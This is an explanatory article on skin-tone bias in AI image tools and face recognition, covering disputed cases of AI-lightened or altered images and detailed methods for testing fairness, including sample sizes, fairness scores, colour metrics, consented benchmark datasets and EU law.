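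Using the same photograph each time meant that differences between people couldn't affect the result. The app made only cartoon-like pictures at the time. A cartoon may reasonably simplify someone's colouring, but there is no artistic reason to do it differently for rich and poor people. The pattern matches what Maurya and colleagues later found when they mentioned income to image generators. The test used only one person's face, though, so it can't show how strong the effect is or whether it is worse for people with darker skin.

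Gietema tested an old version of the app. Apple's *Skapa originalbilder med Image Playground på datorn*, a Swedish support page for macOS 27, mentions realistic pictures and recommends them only for people over 18. Repeating the test would matter more now because viewers could mistake a realistic picture for a photograph.

### What counts as "normal"

In each of these cases, the user hadn't asked for different skin. BBC Wales tested an explicit request about looks by giving five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that in the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the visible differences, while Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, Gemini refused as well.

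The three tools that made the edit left the person's clothes and hair unchanged, so they could evidently change one part of a picture and keep others, at least in these examples. The fault was in treating a scar as abnormal, which the instruction assumed. Refusing makes sense for an instruction like this one, but someone who wants a new jacket needs an editor that makes the change and leaves their skin alone.

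The same report describes a case closer to unrequested lightening. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare genetic skin condition, found that a photograph in a workplace newsletter showed her with smooth skin, without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva said its software doesn't automatically retouch photographs and that it was looking into the case, but the cause is still unclear.

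Some users want their skin smoothed or lightened, as the popularity of earlier beauty filters shows, but the person who asks for the edit isn't always the person in the picture. PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI as it's used to make her* (2026) describes how the British presenter Katie Piper, who survived an acid attack in 2008, responded after someone used Grok to make her "look normal". She said she didn't need reassurance, but asked what would happen if the target were a teenager or someone newly injured.

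### A model and his "white twin"

The most prominent dispute about skin tone and consent involves an advertisement for the menswear retailer Peter Jackson. Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model who had worked for the company, walked past its shop in Pitt Street, Sydney, and saw a picture of a man he described to his agent as his "white twin". He made his complaint public about two years later, in June 2026. He alleges that the company used AI to reshape his nose and the area around his eyes and to lighten his skin and eye colour, and that this was racial discrimination. He also says that his contract covered only the brand's digital channels and that the company should have paid him for the new picture.

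AfroTech reports that the company acknowledged using "AI-assisted tools" that produced a "substantially transformed image". The company denies that it altered the picture because of his race, and says it paid him in full for the shoot and used his unaltered pictures in line with their agreement.

The case is a complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission, as *Australian Model Accuses Brand Of Using AI To "Whitewash" His Image* (Katsha, 2026) reports. Some outlets have instead called it a lawsuit, for example in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI to 'whitewash'* (Caldwell, 2026). The model was still pursuing the complaint in July 2026, and no outcome has been reported since. There may never be a public finding, because the Commission removes names from its summaries of settled complaints and the parties settle without admitting liability.

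The company's reply also leaves open whether someone asked for lighter skin or the software lightened it while making another change. Seo and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible, but they can't show what happened here. Paloma Buhagiar Cole, a lawyer helping Emeghebo, argues that people are responsible either way because they chose to use the picture. Her argument is strong if the staff who approved the advertisement had the original photograph to compare it with.

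An earlier case raised the same question of who was responsible. OECD's *AI-Altered Runway Photo Erases Model's Racial Identity* (2023) reports that Shereen Wu, an Asian-American model, accused the designer Michael Costello of sharing an AI-altered runway photograph that gave her a white woman's face. According to Thred, Costello reportedly told her that the picture was "likely edited" or made by AI and that he had no control over it. He had still chosen to publish it, even if he hadn't made it, and he later took it down.

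### Consent and disclosure

Other models have objected to AI versions of themselves without complaining about skin tone. OECD's *Model Sues Fashion Brand Over Unauthorized AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a suit by Francheska Pujols, who accused the American retailer Rainbow Shops of using AI to put her in suggestive poses after her contract had expired. Fashion Quarterly's *Why the debate around AI-generated models matters* reports that she has since dropped the suit. In New Zealand, Elijah Timmins-Scanlon claims that the fashion label Huffer used AI to make new campaign pictures of models, according to Crutchley's *'I saw an ad that looked like me'* (2026).

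The law may not help much. A campaigner's petition, *STOP AI IMAGE THEFT*, points out that Australia has no law specifically on the unauthorised use of a person's image, and that the photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph. Discrimination law offers another route, but it requires a link to race, and Peter Jackson denies there was one. *Human Rights Commission concerned over A.I deepfakes* (Watson, 2026) reports the Commission's broader warning that synthetic media fuels discrimination.

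A contract can fill some of the gap by stating whether the client may alter the pictures with AI, where the results may appear and what the model earns from them. General permission for "AI editing" would not be enough, because a model who agrees to a new background has no reason to expect a new skin tone. Letting the model approve the final picture would deal with changes nobody predicted. An employer could also let staff approve their newsletter pictures at almost no cost.

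Labelling a picture as AI-edited is less useful here, because viewers can't tell from the label what has changed. If Emeghebo's account is right, a customer who saw such a label in the shop window would still not have known that the man in the picture was Black. The person using the editor needs a more specific warning. The software has the original photograph, so it could show both faces side by side and flag any change in skin colour before the user saves the result.

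## How should an AI system that handles skin tone be tested?

The right test depends on what the system does. The table shows what to compare and what to report for each of the three main tasks.

| Task | What to compare | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or recognising faces | The system's answer and the person's known identity | Failed captures, misses and false matches for each group |
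| Generating pictures | The skin tones produced for each prompt and a reference distribution | The share of each tone and the distance from the reference |
| Editing pictures | The same skin before and after the edit | The change in lightness and the overall change in colour |

### Planning a recognition test

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) covers how to test whether biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or other bodily features, work equally well for different groups. The tests include failures to capture a face, missed matches and false matches. The standard doesn't cover software that guesses age, gender or emotion, and ISO/IEC already lists it for revision.

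Before the test, the tester must write a plan that states which groups to compare, how to determine who belongs to each, how large a gap would matter and how many people to recruit. A tester who decides these things after seeing the results can pick the grouping that makes the system look best. The standard treats skin lightness as a continuous variable, so a tester can also show how the error rate changes with skin lightness without dividing people into groups. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

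Error rates broken down only by skin tone can miss large differences within a group. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Britain's police database, for example, the rate of false results was far higher for Black women than for Black men, which the overall figure for Black people did not show. A tester should therefore report each error rate by skin tone, and by skin tone and gender together.

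The test should use the same match threshold as the operator, who should repeat the test if that threshold changes, as it did when British police dropped a stricter setting. The test should also apply the same threshold to every group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) criticises older research that gave each group its own threshold, because this yields "overly optimistic results in terms of fairness". Separate thresholds hide the differences in similarity scores that cause many false matches.

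The choice of test pictures matters too. *SynthFaces* (2026) found that AgeDB-30, a widely used set of face pictures, is 88% white, and that another set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, is 66% white and 75% male. If a system is right for 99% of white people and 90% of everyone else, its overall accuracy on a test set that is 88% white would be 97.9%, which hides the gap between the groups. To measure false matches, the tester should mainly compare pictures of different people from the same group, as NIST and *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) do.

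### How many people are enough?

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A face scanner that fails for one dark-skinned person in 100 would complete a test on 300 dark-skinned people without any failures about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that a false match rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match.

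Comparisons between faces are rarely independent. Three hundred people make 44,850 pairs, but each person appears in 299 of them, so one person with a common type of face can cause many of the false matches. Testers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and measures how much the result varies. *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* shows that the ordinary bootstrap isn't valid for face comparisons and that testers need to recentre the results.

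Finding a gap between two groups takes more people than checking one group. Suppose a system misses 1% of light-skinned people and 3% of dark-skinned people. A tester would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Three bands of skin tone and two genders make six groups, which would require about 4,600 people, more than ten times the number of volunteers in the British laboratory's tests.

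### Difference or ratio?

Suppose a system makes 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons for one group and 5 in 10,000 for another. The second rate is five times the first, but the difference is 0.04 percentage points, which would appear as zero in a summary rounded to one decimal place. ISO/IEC's standard accepts both ratios and differences as descriptions of a gap.

Whether the ratio or the difference between the two rates matters more depends on how many comparisons the system makes. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone makes only a few attempts, so either rate would keep nearly all thieves out. In a police search of 10,000 photographs, if the comparisons are independent, the first group's rate of 1 in 10,000 gives at least one false match in 63% of searches, and the second group's rate of 5 in 10,000 does so in 99%. The ratio is the better warning here, but it can exaggerate when there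 are few errors. If one group has one error and another has five in tests of a million comparisons each, the ratio is again five, but it is based on only six errors. Testers should publish the ratio and the difference, along with the number of errors and comparisons behind them.

### Putting the errors into one score

A buyer comparing dozens of algorithms may want a single fairness score for each. Three scores have been especially influential in face recognition. Each combines every group's false match rate (F) and miss rate (M), using a weight α between 0 and 1 to set how much false matches count.

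Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α(max F − min F) + (1 − α)(max M − min M)]

NIST's Inequity Rate uses ratios:

IR = (max F / min F)^α × (max M / min M)^(1 − α)

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, proposed a third measure, GARBE, based on the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. For *n* groups with error rates *x* and an average of x̄:

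G = [n / (n − 1)] × ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

GARBE = αG(F) + (1 − α)G(M)

A made-up example with two systems and two groups of people shows how these scores can disagree. False matches and misses count equally in it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 10,000 comparisons | 1 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| Misses | 2% and 2% | 2% and 4% |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate (best score 1) | 0.9998 | 0.99 |
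| Inequity Rate (best score 1) | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| GARBE (best score 0) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

System A does better on the first score, and System B does better on the other two. Misses are far more common than false matches, so a two-point difference in misses outweighs a fivefold ratio in false matches when the score adds the differences. System B is probably the better choice for a police search, where false matches can lead to wrongful arrests, but System A may be better for a door lock because it shuts fewer people out.

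Howard and colleagues found the same problem in NIST's results for 126 real algorithms. More than 95% of the Fairness Discrepancy Rates were between 0.9 and 1. α usually had to be at least 0.99 for false matches to affect the score as much as misses did, so a buyer who left it at 0.5 would in effect be ignoring false matches. The Inequity Rate didn't have this fault, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if one group has no errors. GARBE met all three of the team's criteria for a usable score, which is unsurprising because the team wrote the criteria and designed GARBE after finding the faults in the other two measures.

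GARBE has its own weakness, which the team acknowledges. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the tester merges the first two groups, each group has 10 errors and the coefficient falls to zero. The coefficient can also improve when more people are badly served. If four groups have error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 5%, it is 0.5. If the rates are 1%, 5%, 5% and 5%, it drops to 0.25, because most groups now share the same high error rate.

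The other two scores can't distinguish between those cases, since the highest and lowest rates are the same in both. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing measures for overlooking the groups in between. The worst group's error rate should therefore always appear beside the score.

A fairness score also doesn't measure whether the system works, since a face scanner that rejects everybody treats all groups equally. Howard and colleagues suggest plotting each algorithm's fairness score against its overall miss rate and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. That left 9 of the 126. One of the nine missed about 0.22% of true matches and had a GARBE score of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% but had a fairer score of 0.37. The plot can't settle which one to buy, but it shows how much accuracy or fairness the buyer would give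 up with each.

### Certification when the measures disagree

*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reports on research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which compared fairness measures for face recognition and found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the study covered 19 measures under varied conditions, and the right one depends on the type of bias. Fime sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that fairness is hard to assess, but the conclusion fits the arithmetic above.

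*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a smaller study with a similar title, is much weaker evidence. It tested two face recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild and reported strong disagreement between measures, with an index of about 1.0 to 1.1, where 0 means full agreement. But Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographics. In his results table, accuracy, false matches and misses also all rank the four groups in the same order. His formula gives an index of about 0.9 for that table as it stands, but reversing the accuracy figures, so that higher is worse as with the error rates, lowers it to about 0.02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from mixing a measure where higher is better with measures where higher is worse.

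A certificate that calls a system "fair" should also name the measure, the weight, the groups and the threshold, and give the error rates for each group so that a buyer who prefers another measure can calculate it. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the ISO standard calls for differences and ratios for each group and doesn't prescribe one overall score. In *Beyond base metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) add that combining the gaps between many subgroups into one number is a choice that testers often overlook.

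The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies face and fingerprint systems. Version 4.0 of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) introduced an evaluation of differences between demographic groups but made it optional, so some certified products may never have had such a test.

### Testing an image generator

The tester first fixes a list of prompts, the number of pictures for each, and the reference distribution. Choosing that reference involves a value judgement, so it is best to publish the choice before the test and to compare the results with more than one. A simple way to measure how far the output is from the reference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

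TVD = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here *p* is a skin tone's share of the generated pictures and *q* is its share of the reference. The result runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, and equals the share of generated pictures that would have to change to match the reference.

Suppose 96% of the people a model generates have light skin, 3% have medium skin and 1% have dark skin. The table compares this with two possible references.

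| Skin tone | Output | Equal thirds | Difference | 60/25/15 mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 96% | 33.3% | 62.7 | 60% | 36 |
| Medium | 3% | 33.3% | 30.3 | 25% | 22 |
| Dark | 1% | 33.3% | 32.3 | 15% | 14 |
| Half the sum | | | 62.7 | | 36 |

The distance is about 0.63 from equal thirds and 0.36 from the second mix. Both comparisons use the same pictures, so a company could cut its reported bias by more than 40% just by changing the reference. Here the output is far too light by either standard, and that conclusion is much more reliable than either number alone.

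The distance does not show which skin tones are overrepresented. Output that was 96% dark, 3% medium and 1% light would also score 0.63 against equal thirds. The distance also ignores the order of the tones, so replacing all the dark-skinned people with light-skinned ones gives the same score as replacing all the medium-skinned people with light-skinned ones. The tester should therefore publish the share of each tone as well.

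Chance produces some distance even in a fair model. If a generator is equally likely to produce each of three skin tones, sets of 30 pictures will have an average distance of about 0.10, and sets of 300 about 0.03. A distance of 0.08 from 30 pictures is therefore no evidence of bias.

Pooling results from different prompts can hide the worst stereotypes. A model might make 50 pictures of doctors, all with light skin, and 50 of prisoners, all with dark skin. The pooled pictures would score a perfect 0 against a reference of half light and half dark, but each prompt on its own would score 0.5. Testers should score each prompt separately and include pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a high or low income.

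Besides checking default output, the tester should request each skin tone by name and record how often the model produces it, since a model may produce dark skin on request but not pale skin. A few prompts should describe people whose appearance is already determined, either by historical fact, as with German soldiers in 1943, or by the user's instructions.

### Testing an image editor

For an editor, the most useful figure is the signed change in lightness:

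ΔL* = L*(after) − L*(before)

A positive number means that the skin became lighter. The tester should also calculate the overall colour distance, ΔE, which includes shifts towards red or yellow. The tester needs both figures. If an editor lightens one person by 6 units and darkens another by 6, the average signed change is 0, but the average colour distance is at least 6. The distance alone would not show whether an editor tends to lighten skin.

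The tester also needs a control, which is a copy of the photograph that goes through the same steps without an edit, because uploading, resizing and saving can change a photograph's colours. If the editor redraws every picture, the tester can submit a second copy with an instruction to leave everything as it is, which shows how much the redrawing alone changes the skin.

Suppose a woman's forehead starts with an L* of 40, an a* of 12 and a b* of 16. After the system is told to give her a new jacket, the values are 46, 10 and 15. The change in lightness is +6, and the colour distance is √(36 + 4 + 1), or 6.4. If the unedited copy comes back with an L* of 41, processing accounts for one of the six units of lightness and the edit for about five.

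The main test of an image editor should use instructions that give no reason to change the lighting, such as adding a jacket or swapping a pair of glasses. The tester can also measure a plain object that should stay the same, such as a grey wall. If the wall became lighter by as much as the skin did, the editor probably brightened the whole picture. That is still an error, but it has a different cause from lightening only the skin.

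Image editors start from random noise, so the tester should run each instruction on each photograph several times. The tester should then average the runs for each person before comparing groups, so that many edits of one portrait don't count as evidence about many people. The tester should also report the share of instructions that the editor carried out, because an editor that leaves every photograph unchanged preserves skin tone perfectly.

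### When the judge is wrong

Large tests usually rely on software to label skin tone, and its mistakes can make the results show a bias that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 pictures of people, 40 of whom have dark skin. If the software correctly labels 80% of those 40 and wrongly labels 5% of the other 960 as dark-skinned, it will count 32 + 48 = 80 dark-skinned people, twice the true number.

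If the tester knows both error rates, a simple correction recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here *s* is the share of dark-skinned people whom the classifier labels correctly, and *f* is the share of others whom it wrongly labels as dark. In the example, (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives 0.04, or 40 people in 1,000. The correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on these pictures as on the ones used to check it, so error rates from real photographs may not apply to glossy generated portraits.

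In a recognition test, random errors in labelling people's skin tone make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a system misses 2% of light-skinned people and 8% of dark-skinned people. If the groups are equal in size and the skin-tone classifier puts 20% of each group in the other, the reported miss rates will be 3.2% and 6.8%, so a fourfold gap will look only about twofold.

Errors that are not random can enlarge a gap instead. If an underexposed photograph makes a light-skinned man look dark and also causes the system to miss him, the test records a failure on dark skin. ISO/IEC's standard warns about this kind of error, with the example of a lens distortion that affects both the estimate of someone's group and the face match. It says testers should record each person's group separately and not infer it from the picture under test. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference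 for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) instead tries to make the classifiers that infer group more dependable. Better classifiers would help with old collections of photographs, but they can't fully replace a colour meter when the people are available to be measured.

Testers can't measure a generated person's skin with a colour meter, so they often use a vision-language model to judge the output of generators and editors. Clothes, surroundings or a stated race can influence the model's scores, which may partly explain why Seo and colleagues' audit recorded much more skin lightening with AI judges than with human raters.

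Testers can reduce these errors by hiding the prompt and the person's race from the judge, cropping out clothes and background, and showing the edited picture first in half of the comparisons. They should also include identical pairs and pairs in which they have lightened or darkened the skin by a known amount. If the judge reports lightening in 20% of the identical pairs, a similar rate in the real test isn't evidence that the system lightens skin.

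Testers can also check a judge by photographing the same people under several lights. A person's skin doesn't change between a window and a desk lamp, so any change in the judge's label is an error. A judge that labels one man shade 5 by the window and shade 7 under the lamp can't detect a bias of one shade. It might still detect that 96% of the people in an image generator's pictures have light skin.

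Human raters should then check a sample of the pictures that covers every skin tone. A random sample of 100 from the generator above would contain only about four dark-skinned people, too few to show how well the judge recognises them. Human ratings are imperfect too, because people tend to see a Black face as darker than a white face of the same lightness. For edits, measuring the colour of the same patch of skin before and after avoids this bias.

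### Whose faces?

All these tests need pictures of real people, and some early attempts to improve fairness used pictures without permission. IBM used about a million pictures from Flickr for its Diversity in Faces dataset. *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020) calls the dataset non-consensual and argues that informed consent is meaningless unless researchers obtain it beforehand.

Many of the pictures that researchers collect online carry Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that computer vision researchers often treat such a licence as permission for any use. But the licence covers only copyright, and the person in the picture may never have agreed to anything. The same survey describes a dataset that was supposed to contain only celebrities but also included people who simply had an online presence. Its makers withdrew it.

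Meta paid 3,011 people in the United States to appear in about 45,000 videos for Casual Conversations, a dataset released in 2021. Participants stated their own age and gender, and trained annotators labeled their Fitzpatrick skin type. Meta's researchers used the videos to test the five winning deepfake detectors from a public contest and found that the detectors did worse on darker skin. A second version of the dataset, released in 2023, covered 5,567 people in seven countries and added ratings on the Monk skin tone scale.

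Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, followed in November 2025. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* describes 10,318 images of nearly 2,000 people from 81 jurisdictions. Most participants supplied about six pictures of themselves. They can withdraw their consent at any time and keep their pay, which Sony required to be at least the local minimum wage. Companies may use the pictures to look for bias but not to train their products, with a narrow exception for tools that reduce bias.

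*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists the remaining risks. Somebody could sell the pictures or use them to make deepfakes, and a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries. Sony told participants about these risks and kept details such as disability and country of residence out of the public release. It also ran reverse image searches to catch contributors who had submitted pictures from the web. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* adds that an image model painted over bystanders and that reviewers checked the results.

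FHIBE is especially useful for skin tone because participants reported both their natural skin tone and the tone that appeared in each picture. Reviewers could correct the apparent tone but not the natural one. A tester can therefore check whether a system fails on people with dark skin or on pictures where the skin looks dark. However, both labels come from people choosing colours from a palette, not from instrument measurements of their skin.

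Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that the benchmark exposed some models that got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyles and others that associated African ancestry with rural settings. The first finding fits the earlier evidence that hair causes errors in gender classifiers. FHIBE's detailed labels for hair, pose and background make such causes easier to find than race labels alone would.

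The benchmark is small for some purposes. If its 2,000 people fell evenly into ten groups, each would have 200, and a system that made no errors on one group in the test could still fail for 1.5% of such people. The benchmark includes no children. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that including them would have made the data more diverse, but that their privacy and rights made it too complicated. Because people can withdraw, the collection may change from year to year, so testers should record which version they used. The minimum wage paid to contributors covers only the time they spend, though companies may go on using their pictures for years.

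### What EU law allows

Testing for bias requires data about the people in the test, and European data protection law restricts the use of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. The law doesn't mention skin tone, but a skin-tone label attached to an identifiable face could reveal someone's ethnic origin, so a cautious tester would treat it as sensitive.

In 2026, the EU amended its AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It came into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

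Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data, as an exception, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit reuse of the data, protect it with up-to-date security, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a extends the permission to providers and users of other AI systems and models, which could include image generators and editors.

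The EU's data protection authorities had considered the draft in January. National Law Review reports that they wanted such use to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. Their caution is reasonable, because a file linking faces to ethnic origin could do serious harm if it leaked or the police obtained it.

The duty to delete the data makes good testing harder, since a system may need a new test after every update. A company can instead rely on consent as its legal basis, by paying volunteers who explicitly agree to repeated testing. It can then keep using their pictures until they withdraw consent.

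Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems do require examining training and test data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these rules will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. Those uses include identifying people remotely by their faces.

### A checklist for testers

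- Before the test, write down the groups, the size of gap that would matter and, for a generator, the reference distribution.
- Use pictures of people who agreed to this use, and record their skin tone separately from the pictures under test.
- Test the version, camera and match threshold that people will actually use.
- Give the errors and the number of trials for each skin tone, and for each skin tone with gender, with a margin of error.
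- Show gaps as both differences and ratios, and name the worst-served group.
- For a generator, publish the shares for each prompt and compare them with more than one reference.
- For an editor, report the signed change in L*, the overall colour distance, the unedited control and how many instructions it carried out.
- Check any classifier or AI judge against human ratings and against the same people under different lights.
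- Repeat the test after every change to the model, the camera or the threshold.
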